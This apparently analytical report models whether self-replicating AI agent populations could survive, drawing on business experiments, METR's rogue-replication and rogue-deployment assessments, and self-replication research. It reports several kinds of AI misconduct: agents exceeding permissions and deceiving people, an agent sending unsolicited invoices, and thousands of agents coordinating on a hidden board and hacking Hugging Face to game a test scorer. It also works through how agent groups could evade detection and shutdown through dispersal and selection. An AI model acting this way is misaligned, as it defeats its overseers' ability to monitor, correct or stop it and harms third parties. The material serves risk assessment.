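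An agent based on Google's Gemini has run a café with human staff in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of the spending was for setup, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the model's input.

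Online businesses need no staff. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800 and purchases cost $360, which comes to $6.27 per agent per hour. At that rate, an agent paying all its own costs would have spent its $300 in two days.

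The agents sent 2,797 emails but attracted only 11 real visitors. Even a business that sold to 1.7% of its visitors would have an 83% chance of making no sales to 11 visitors. The result therefore mainly shows that the agents failed to attract visitors, and it hardly measures their ability to sell.

Advertising brought in more people in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and that the rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to potential customers.

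| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business | Best and worst business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 | −$18 and −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 | −$95 and −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 | −$130 and −$311 |

None of these results includes the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent little on advertising and interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned paying customers away. A self-funding copy losing money at the same rate would run out of its $1,000 in 36 days, or sooner once it also had to pay for its model.

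Fable 5.2 came closer to a working business than its second place suggests. All its sales came through advertisements, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, so it had about 650 clicks. Its total spending was $1,711, or $2.64 per click, and the average sale brought in $63. If each click counts as an attempt, the break-even rate is

2.64 / 63 ≈ 4.2%.

Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. If Fable 5.2 had matched that figure, it would have come close to covering its spending, though not the cost of its computing. Three days is also a short time to recover the cost of starting a business.

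A population could sustain itself even if most of its businesses lost money, by testing many, closing the failures and copying the successes. None of the 15 businesses tested was profitable, but the true share of profitable businesses could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The average test lost $183, so if one business in ten were profitable, finding it would cost about $1,650 in failed tests, excluding computing costs. However, copies running the same business would soon compete for the same customers.

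### Agents told to pay for their own computing

A few projects have made an agent's survival depend on its budget. None of those described here documents an agent that covered its costs with its own earnings.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that had to earn their continued operation, although people created their accounts and repaired failures. A post titled *the paper got rejected here is what it cost*, on a blog that appears to belong to the first agent, samiopenlife, puts the agent's spending so far at $2,370. That money paid for 49 essays and a rejected paper, among other things. According to the post, someone else pays for the model, and attempts to raise money online have not changed this.

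*Automaton*, a program for self-funding agents, is advertised as "the first AI that can earn its own existence". In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis, an agent on a related hosting service, reports paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days. An agent with some starting money can pay its bills for that long without any income. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) covers only spending. Its protocol charges an agent for every cycle of operation and stops the agent when its balance is too low.

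*Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a more encouraging case, an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents per post. The paper also mentions a model that costs about one dollar per hour to run, or $168 per week. An income like this could just cover a very cheap agent if it continued, but one good week does not show that it would. These projects also relied on ordinary business. Crime, whose possible revenue METR has estimated, would bring different payments and risks.

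The clearest record of agents running out of money comes from a simulation that used energy as its currency. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave each of six agents 38 units of energy. Each agent used 3 units per day to stay alive and 0.08 for every call to the model. Agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving cybersecurity challenges, and those with no energy left dropped out.

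Across 12 such worlds, the agents solved 62 of the 89 challenges they answered (70%). They earned only 944 units, while their upkeep and model calls used about 3,840. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days, compared with the roughly eight days it would have lasted on its starting energy alone. In four other worlds, where the instructions did not mention survival, every agent died.

The agents failed because they attempted too little paid work. On average, each agent submitted one answer every nine days, but at their rates of success and spending, each needed to submit one about every two days. The three challenges offered each day paid 70 units in total, and six agents used about 29 units a day, so there was enough work to support them. A copy that succeeds often enough to profit on its average job can still fail to cover its daily costs if it attempts too few jobs.

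### Reputation

The formula c/v treats every job as separate, but an agent that fails a job may also lose future work from that customer. Suppose winning a new customer costs $150, close to the $156 that Fable 5.2 spent per sale. Each attempt costs $50 and each success pays $200. If customers never return, even a perfect agent only breaks even. If 80% of customers return after a success and none return after a failure, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 62.5%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would make an average profit of $314 per customer, because the average customer would give it 3.6 jobs.

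Agents can also lose customers before doing any work. In the test by Bottleneck Labs, one agent sent so many unwanted messages to job seekers that a recipient started a public discussion about its business, and an email provider temporarily blocked another agent. Copies that trade under the same name would share this damage, while copies under new names would start with no customers.

### A few large losses

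Rare mistakes can use up the profit from many successful jobs. If an agent makes a profit of $30 per attempt, but one attempt in a hundred leads to an additional loss of $3,000, it only breaks even. A benchmark that only counts accepted work would give the agent the same success rate with or without that loss.

Customers may cause such losses on purpose. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. The same arguments might work on every copy of a model, so many shops could lose their stock once one customer finds an argument that works.

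An agent's own actions can also create large debts. Qwen 3.8, one of the models in Bottleneck Labs' test, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The researchers cancelled them all. If people had paid and then demanded refunds, the agent could have owed many times its starting capital.

### Going broke with a profitable business

A copy with little money can also fail through bad luck, even if its average profit is positive. Take again a job that costs $50 to attempt and pays $200. Let r be the probability that the copy's balance ever falls $50 below its present level. If the next attempt fails, this happens immediately. If it succeeds, the copy is $150 richer and would have to lose $50 four times over. Hence

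r = (1 − p) + p × r⁴.

A copy that starts with enough money for m attempts goes broke with probability r^m. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory.

| Success rate | Average profit per attempt | Risk of going broke with $100 | With $500 | With $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | $10 | 77% | 28% | 8% |
| 35% | $20 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 41.3% | $33 | 45% | 2% | 0.03% |

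A copy that starts with $500 and has a 30% success rate is profitable on average but still has a 28% risk of going broke. More starting money reduces the risk sharply, but only if the success rate is above break-even. At the break-even rate of 25%, every copy goes broke if it works for long enough.

Dividing money with a new copy does not in itself make a copy's line more likely to die out, as long as the copies' luck is independent. Suppose a copy with $1,000 and a 30% success rate gives half its money to a new copy. Each then has a 28% risk of going broke, and the chance that both do is 0.28², or 8%, the same as if the first copy had kept everything. Dividing the money also doubles the number of attempts they can make at the same time. Only the cost of copying adds to the risk, so if setting up the new copy costs $200, the chance that both go broke rises to 13%.

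Copies can also share one account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes this arrangement as likely to appear early because it lets a developer profit from all the copies. An unlucky copy can then keep running on the others' earnings, but one large mistake could use up everyone's money. The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulation kept separate accounts and sometimes helped each other. In the 12 main worlds, 34 transfers went to agents that did not have enough energy for their next day, and 30 of the recipients survived it. But the transfers added no energy to the group, which was spending four times what it earned.

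## METR's assessments of rogue agents and the cost of being noticed

Copies that share a bank account can all go broke through one large mistake, and copies that run on one company's servers can all be shut down once someone notices one of them. The evaluation group METR has twice assessed agents' ability to operate without permission. In 2024 it found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying on a large scale. In early 2026 it found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not protect them against a determined effort to shut them down.

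The risk of detection makes reliability more valuable. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the whole population, raising the success rate from 33% to 90% gives the population 18 times as many successes before exposure, although it multiplies R by only 2.7.

### The 2024 threat model

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) considered agents that nobody controls and that use money and computing power to run more copies of themselves. They found no decisive obstacle that would keep such a population small.

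METR considered crime as a source of income for rogue agents. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they earned $200 million and spent it all on computing, they could keep about 3,600 agents running all year at $6.27 per agent per hour, the cost in Bottleneck Labs' business test, or nearly 23,000 at one dollar an hour.

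The estimate starts from a share of the market, so it does not establish how often the agents would have to succeed. They would have to win that share from human criminals, who can use AI models too. A failed fraud can also harm the agents more than a failed sales offer, because an intended victim who recognizes the fraud may report it.

Agents have no legal identity, which could make it harder for them to buy GPUs. Clymer and his co-authors did not consider this decisive, partly because shops sell gaming GPUs to the public. They estimated that these GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run models. After consulting experts, they concluded that authorities trying to shut the population down would probably fail to find most of its computing power if the agents spread it widely and hid it competently. METR's later work gives reason to doubt that agents would be competent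 at hiding it.

METR's authors disagreed about whether agents only just able to sustain themselves would reach a dangerous scale. Each such agent would make, on average, barely more than one copy of itself over its lifetime (an R just above 1). At R = 1.1, the formula 1/R gives a population started by one agent a 91% chance of dying out. If defenders shortened each copy's life by 10%, R would fall just below 1.

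METR gave this scenario lower priority than other threats but still thought the abilities involved were worth testing, because they could make other risks from agents worse. The ranking may partly reflect doubts about minimally capable agents, since other dangers could become serious sooner if the first agents able to replicate stayed few. By 2026 METR was studying agents inside the companies that built them, where plenty of computing power was already within reach.

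### Small deployments that agents could not protect

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents would not have to copy themselves or earn money, since they could use the company's computers. A rogue deployment is therefore easier to achieve than a self-sustaining population, but the company can switch it off as long as it stays on those computers.

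METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

One reason was that their abilities were uneven. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent that has been detected cannot undo this by trying again, as it can with a faulty program.

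The evidence on motive was also mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

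The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the role of an AI model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read that reasoning as it could have read the notes. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

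These are expert judgements, and METR did not estimate a numerical probability of detection. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings about February and March may not apply to agents in late 2026.

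### How shared exposure changes the value of reliability

In the formula R = a × p, a failed attempt uses up one of a copy's attempts and does no other harm. Suppose instead that each failure also has a chance d of exposing the whole population, which then ends. An attempt fails and exposes the population with probability (1 − p)d, so the population makes 1/((1 − p)d) attempts on average before that happens. A share p of them succeed, which gives an expected number of successes before exposure of

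p / ((1 − p)d).

At d = 1%, agents average about 49 successes before exposure if p = 0.33 and 900 if p = 0.90. The more reliable agents succeed 2.7 times as often per attempt, and because they fail less often, they also make 6.7 times as many attempts before exposure. Multiplying these two ratios gives the factor of 18.

| Success rate | R with four attempts per copy | Expected successes before exposure (d = 1%) | Chance of at least 100 successes before exposure |
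|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.3 | 49 | 13% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100 | 37% |
| 81% | 3.2 | 426 | 79% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 900 | 89% |
| 99% | 4.0 | 9,900 | 99% |

When reliability is already high, improving it further hardly changes R but greatly increases the expected number of successes. Going from 90% to 99% raises R by a tenth and multiplies the expected successes by eleven. The view that agents must be nearly perfect is therefore better supported when one failure can end everything than when failures only waste time.

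The last two columns assume that the population keeps making attempts until someone exposes it. Under that assumption, exposure eventually comes even if R is above 1, as long as p is below 100% and d is above zero. Growth brings it sooner because more copies make more attempts per day. If every copy made one attempt per hour at p = 0.33, a founder's line would reach 50 copies in about 14 hours at its average growth rate. By then it would have made about 149 attempts, the number expected before exposure.

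The factor of 18 also depends on successful copies never being noticed. A successful copy may be easier to notice than a failed one, since it has to move a large model and then keep running. If successes exposed the population 0.1% of the time and failures 1%, the expected numbers would be 47 and 474, a factor of 10. If both exposed it 1% of the time, the numbers would be 33 and 90, and the factor would again be only 2.7.

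Some failures, however, do not expose the agent. In Palisade Research's test, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 runs, failed in 24 after starting work and refused in 46. If each of the 70 unsuccessful runs carried a 1% risk of exposure, the model would average 17 successes before being exposed. If refusals carried no risk, it would average 50. The success rate excluding refusals is therefore the better guide to exposure, even where refusals count as failures in calculating R.

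Defenders can offset better agents by raising d, but d has to rise in proportion to the odds of success, p/(1 − p). If the agents' success rate rose from 33% to 90%, defenders would have to raise d from 1% to about 18% to keep the expected number of successes at 49.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit given flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the US Senate that there were about 10,000 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000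 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

By sharing the work, the agents reached several milestones that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They built tools for one another and divided the research among themselves. While active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the result would help the rest. One such failure can raise the success rate of hundreds of other agents, whereas an agent working alone has little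 use for the experiment because it may not be able to continue afterwards.

This is an observed case of the pooling that Crawley and Tanaka assumed in their model of agent populations. However, METR did not measure how much the pooling raised any success rate, and found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer the test required. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they spent much of their effort on this supposed obstacle. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the method they already had. They had no reliable way to recognise success, and hundreds of agents working together did not correct the error.

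The board also led the agents to the same target. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face on 11 July and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped other work to join in. Of the 533 agents active on the board in that period, more than 90% took part. They gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal systems but found nothing that helped them fool the scorer.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator METR identified in the attack. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut the agents' access to its systems on 13 July. By then the agents had not reached their main goal.

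OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Each message the agents sent on the board evidently had a low chance of alerting OpenAI. If that chance had been 1%, the alert would have come after 100 messages on average, but the agents sent more than a thousand in the first few hours.

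That chance depends on monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert that early would have come before hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

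The group was not a self-sustaining population, because OpenAI had launched every agent and paid for its computing. Agents on the board recruited others from new batches, and they could not have replaced the members they lost if OpenAI had stopped launching more. Recruitment let the work outlast individual agents, since later arrivals took over the notes and projects of earlier ones. But activity on the board fell sharply when many runs ended at once.

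### Groups that need not fall together

The formula for shared exposure treats the population as one group. A population divided into separate groups can lose one and keep the others. Let f be the share of successful attempts that start a new group which does not fall when its parent group does. Before its exposure, each group then starts an average of

f × p / ((1 − p)d)

further groups, and the population can last only if this number is above 1. It works as a reproduction number for groups. At d = 1% and p = 0.33, one success in 49 would have to start a separate group. If one success in ten did so, a success rate of just over 9% would be enough. Low thresholds are therefore possible even when every exposure destroys a whole group, provided the groups' fates are independent.

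The disadvantage of separation is that groups that do not communicate cannot share what they learn. Suppose ten founders start isolated groups whose attempts succeed 10% of the time, while a single connected group's attempts succeed 33% of the time. At d = 1%, each isolated group can expect about 11 successes before it is exposed, or 111 across all ten, compared with 49 for the connected group. The isolated groups have more successes in total as long as their success rate is above about 4.7%. But this comparison assumes that the groups survive until they are exposed. If each copy gets four attempts, a success rate of 10% gives an R of only 0.4, and the isolated groups would die out before anyone noticed them.

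Several writers treat dispersal as the end of control over agents. Air and colleagues argue that once an agent replicates beyond the infrastructure on which it started, "there is no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents operate across many organisations, no one party can enforce a shutdown on all of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that reliable replication will make monitoring ineffective, as well as server shutdowns.

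That last claim does not always hold, because dispersed copies can still fail together if they rely on one hosted model or share a weakness. Defenders who discover one group can also learn from it how to find the next. If the first exposure raised d from 1% to 5% for the remaining groups, and one success in ten started a separate group, the required success rate would rise from 9% to 33%. As with individual copies, new groups must start faster than defenders find them for the population to last.

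The events at OpenAI offer some evidence that groups can survive separately. METR notes that agents kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after Hugging Face had cut them off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that there had been several rogue groups and that METR could investigate only one of the incidents and had six days at the company. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compares this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escapes.

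In the six days, METR examined about 1,300 records of agent runs, largely with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, and the investigation did not examine whether agents used the same board to attack other targets. It is therefore unclear whether the other groups were independent of the one that attacked Hugging Face or shared its members and tools.

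## Language models that copy themselves with errors, and what selection can repair

Defenders can push a population's reproduction number below 1 by removing copies faster. The population may still survive if some copies do better than others and pass their advantage on. It could then start with a lower success rate than it needs to last.

Natural selection requires that copies vary, that their offspring inherit the variation, and that the variation affect how many working copies each one leaves. Exact copies of a weight file don't vary, so selection can't favor one model over another. If nothing else varies either, a population's R stays at 0.8, for example, until its surroundings change. The Code Red worm also copied itself without variation, so every copy of its first version had the same faulty random-number generator.

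### A model that trains its own successor

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University tested whether language models can meet all three conditions. Most of the models were tiny. The first had about 1.2 million parameters and could only reproduce.

Each model has memorised one text, its genome, which is also a computer program. When prompted, the model writes out the text. A computer then runs this program, which builds a new model and trains it on the same text until the new model can write it out too. Because the model chooses each character at random from the probabilities it has learned, it occasionally writes a wrong one, and the next model learns the text with that error.

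Hintze followed one line for three generations and drew 20 offspring from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. The other 17 offspring contained errors, all of them fatal. In one case, the program saved the new model under a file name that the computer did not look for. At a success rate of 43 in 60, or 72%, a model needs to produce only 1.4 offspring on average to replace itself. This population could grow, but it could not improve because no variant survived.

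Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one working offspring, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The models could therefore inherit variation, although this change did not affect survival.

### What selection improved and what it neglected

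For selection to work, some errors had to change a model slightly instead of breaking it. Hintze wrote a genome with 48 extra lines that together determined settings such as the model's size and how fast it learned. Damage to one of these lines shifted a setting but left the program working. Hintze deliberately chose poor starting settings, so only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

A hundred of these models competed, each with the same amount of computation. Each model used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations, each of which disabled two lines of code by merging them. One made the model larger, and the other raised its learning rate.

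The starting model could produce 24 offspring, of which about 5.5%, or 1.3 on average, would be free of errors. The population was therefore already above the replacement threshold, but it still nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models able to reproduce in generations 1 to 3. Selection improved a population that could barely sustain itself, but the experiment doesn't show that selection could rescue a population below the threshold.

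In an earlier run, Hintze selected the parents of each generation by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out one generation later. Agents spreading without a breeder would not have this problem, since a sterile copy leaves no descendants, however few resources it uses. The problem can arise whenever people select survivors by some measure other than whether they can reproduce.

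Abilities that did not affect reproduction decayed. One line of models carried 100 facts that played no part in selection. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Another line had to catch small falling blocks in a simple game and avoid large ones. It reached a perfect score in 107 steps, largely because its genome varied the game instructions much more than the copying code.

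Results were much worse when the variation affected everything at once. Hintze ran 400 populations whose models copied their own weights with small random changes. The models started with a score of 50% on the same game, and the survivors averaged only 57% to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve other populations stopped mutating because an error had disabled the line of code that changed the weights. Exact copying then spread because it produced no fatal mutants.

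### The cost for a real model

A useful language model contains far more information than it could write out in one text. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained models, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze tested whether this model could replicate by teaching a new one. The parent generated a large body of text, and the new model, which started with random weights, learned to match the parent's predictions for each next token. The parent had also learned a genome containing the program for this process, and it passed the genome on to the new model.

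After training on two billion tokens, the child copied the genome almost perfectly but kept only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks. If every generation kept a third of what it received, the child's grandchildren would have about 4% of the original parent's lead. Making one child took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU and cost $100 to $200. Hintze estimates that training on five times as much text would preserve about two thirds of the parent's knowledge, and that making 100 such children would take four and a half years on one high-end gaming GPU.

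Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write its own genome. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many. Copying the weights as a file takes far less computation and loses nothing, so a capable model would almost certainly spread that way, and any useful variation would have to come from something other than the weights.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how many copying errors a favoured type can tolerate before selection can no longer preserve it. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain the result with two types. Multiply the number of offspring each type leaves by the share that are faithful copies. The favoured type persists only if its product is higher than its rival's. Dividing by the rival's product gives

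Q × σ > 1,

where Q is the favoured type's copying fidelity and σ its reproductive advantage.

Suppose agents with an elaborate set of instructions make three copies each, but only half of the copies keep the instructions intact. The other half become a simpler type that makes two copies, 90% of which are faithful. The elaborate type leaves 1.5 faithful copies on average, and the simpler type leaves 1.8. Since σ is 3/1.8, or 1.67, and Q is 0.5, Q × σ is 0.83. The elaborate type's share of the population shrinks towards zero, although it would have grown on its own. To persist, it would have to copy itself faithfully more than 60% of the time.

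The population in this example keeps growing after it has lost its best type. Bull and colleagues distinguish this loss from extinction, which occurs when no type leaves at least one faithful copy on average. If every error is fatal, as with Hintze's first genome, no inferior type can take over, so the population can't lose its best type without going extinct. The condition for survival is then the familiar R = a × p > 1, where a fatal copying error counts as a failed attempt.

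*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* describes Eigen's threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. Fatal errors impose a similar limit. Hintze's first model made about one error per 5,400 bytes. If a model with this error rate had 24 offspring and every error was fatal, it would leave less than one exact copy on average once its genome exceeded about 17,000 bytes.

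### Copies that differ in their text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, considers agents that reproduce without copying a model. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, differs from others mainly in about 50 kilobytes of text files containing its personality, instructions and history. To reproduce, it copies these files to another server, installs the public software there and connects to a model through a provider.

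A model reciting 50 kilobytes from memory at the error rate of Hintze's first model would produce an exact copy about once in 11,000 tries. Ordinary software copies the files without error, but the agent can edit them, for example by adding a note about what worked, and its copies inherit the edits. The essay predicts that such agents would "mutate quite freely and still function", because a model can usually interpret an altered instruction, whereas altered code often fails. If notes, tools or strategies affect how often copies succeed, all three conditions for selection are met even though the weights stay the same.

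An agent's written instructions seem to carry much of its character. In the *persona self replication experiment* of April 2026, a model playing a fixed character directed the training of a successor, then tried to pick out its own answers from pairs. It was right 98% of the time when the successor lacked the model's written instructions, but only 58% of the time, close to chance, when the successor had them.

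An agent's edits can be better than random errors. One commenter on the essay expects agents to work out what would help them operate better and then start a copy with those changes. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment are some evidence for this. They nearly doubled the success rate at setting up a model, and no copy had to die for the next one to improve. But an agent can misjudge its edits, and in the discussion the essay's author says one of the main unknowns is how successful the average mutated copy would be compared with its parent. Better notes also can't take a population beyond what the underlying model can do.

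When reproduction is cheap, a population can try many variants. Another comment compares a parent that gives all its money to one copy, enough for 500 million tokens, with a parent that divides it among 100 copies, enough for 5 million each. If one of the hundred is tricked out of its money, the other 99 can carry on unless the same trick works on them. Giving the copies different instructions may prevent some of these shared failures, but it would not prevent the model's provider from cutting off their access.

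### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, an experiment by the company Phala Network, tried to breed agents in this way with real money. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied its posts and transactions from January to April 2025 and interviewed two developers. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. An agent could reproduce once its tokens were worth $500,000 in total. Agents that did not reach this value in time, for example within two weeks, were to shut themselves down. Offspring used the same language model as their parents but were meant to inherit randomly altered settings, such as how often to post.

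The founder started in December 2024 and had two offspring, Adam and Eve. They had six offspring between them, those six had four, and those four had one, which had none. The average number of offspring per agent was 2, 3, 0.67, 0.25 and 0 in successive generations. By 18 May 2025, only the founder was alive.

A speculative boom drove much of the early growth. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money flowed into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost at once. Such a boom can temporarily raise almost any agent's R above 1, whatever its settings. The $500,000 rule therefore selected largely for attention from speculators, which is a poor predictor of whether an agent could pay its costs after the boom.

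The agents Adam and Eve also show how quickly copies can diverge without any change in code. They started identical but stored different conversations. When a developer proposed letting people help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Phala's Marvin Tong then drew up different rules for their descendants. Memory also made the agents vulnerable, since users could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending the insult many times.

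The main threat came from traders who bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers changed the launch procedure twice in response. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such interventions make it doubtful whether the agents were evolving in the wild. People made the most important adaptation, and 14 agents are too few to tell whether any inherited setting improved survival.

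The founder's tokens were still worth $1.1 million in May 2025. By late November 2026 they had fallen to about $61,600, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*. That was 99.92% below their peak and about an eighth of the value required for reproduction. Only seven cents' worth traded over 24 hours. It is unclear from the price whether the founder is still running, but an agent could hardly pay for its computing from a market that small.

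### Rescue before extinction

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts quickly enough to survive. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) treats this as a race against extinction, because the population produces fewer new variants as it shrinks.

Take fifty copies that each get ten attempts and succeed 8% of the time, so that R = 0.8. They have 40 offspring on average, then 32 in the next generation, and so on. Before the population dies out, it leaves

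50 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 200

descendants. If one new copy in 1,000 is a better variant, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

The variant must also succeed often enough to sustain itself, and its line must avoid dying out by chance in the first generations. If it succeeds 12% of the time, its R is 1.2 and its line has a 34% chance of lasting, which makes the chance of rescue about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, each with a variant that succeeds 1.5 times as often as its parent.

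| R at the start | Average number of descendants of 50 copies | Chance that a better variant appears | Increase in success rate needed to reach R = 1 | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 36% | 11% | about 20% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 18% | 25% | about 7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 100% | almost none |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 1% | 400% | almost none |

A population closer to the threshold has more time to produce a variant that can sustain itself, and that variant needs a smaller improvement. Stronger countermeasures therefore shorten the population's life and also increase the improvement a variant needs. Lowering R from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the number of descendants from 200 to 50, and a variant must then double its success rate to reach the threshold, instead of raising it by a quarter. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* warns against weak measures because the agents that survive them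 may be the resistant ones, as with bacteria after an incomplete treatment.

A lasting line is more likely if the founders vary. If one of the fifty already has the 12% success rate, its line has a 34% chance of lasting, and no helpful mutation has to arise first. Repeated releases also help. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models diseases that spread poorly among people but keep arriving from animals, and each arrival is another chance to adapt. Releasing ten separate groups of fifty copies with R = 0.8 would give about an even chance that at least one group produced a lasting line.

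Variation can also lower R. If 28% of copies had fatal errors, as with Hintze's first genome, R would fall from 1.1 with exact copying to 0.79. Agents that copy their weights exactly and edit only their notes avoid most of this loss, and they may also find improvements more often. If one new copy in 20 were 50% better, the population with R = 0.8 would have more than a 90% chance of rescue.

The same rate of improvement would rarely save a population that starts at R = 0.2, because the population would need four such improvements in a row, each arising before the previous variant's line died out. The chance of that is about one in 20,000 if one copy in 20 is better, and about one in a hundred billion if one in 1,000 is. A single large improvement could do more. If every copy's success rate rose as much as it did with the notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, a population could go from R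 = 0.54 to R = 1. A population at R = 0.2 would reach only 0.37, so it would also need a better model, many more attempts per copy or an easier environment.

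## How evaluators and sceptics set the pass mark

Whether a population of agents starts at R = 0.2 or R = 0.8 depends on how often its agents succeed, and evaluators use very different standards of success. In a replication test built by the UK government, an AI model can pass despite failing 14 of 15 attempts. Researchers who study reliability want an agent to succeed at the same task nearly every time. Under a simple model of how agents fail, going from 10% to 99% success on the same task takes about four and a half years of progress.

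### RepliBench and its pass mark

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the test, RepliBench, in 2025. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) divides replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Its 86 tasks are grouped into 20 "task families". In one family, the model has to open an account with a cloud provider. In another, it has to set up a copy that can set up a further copy.

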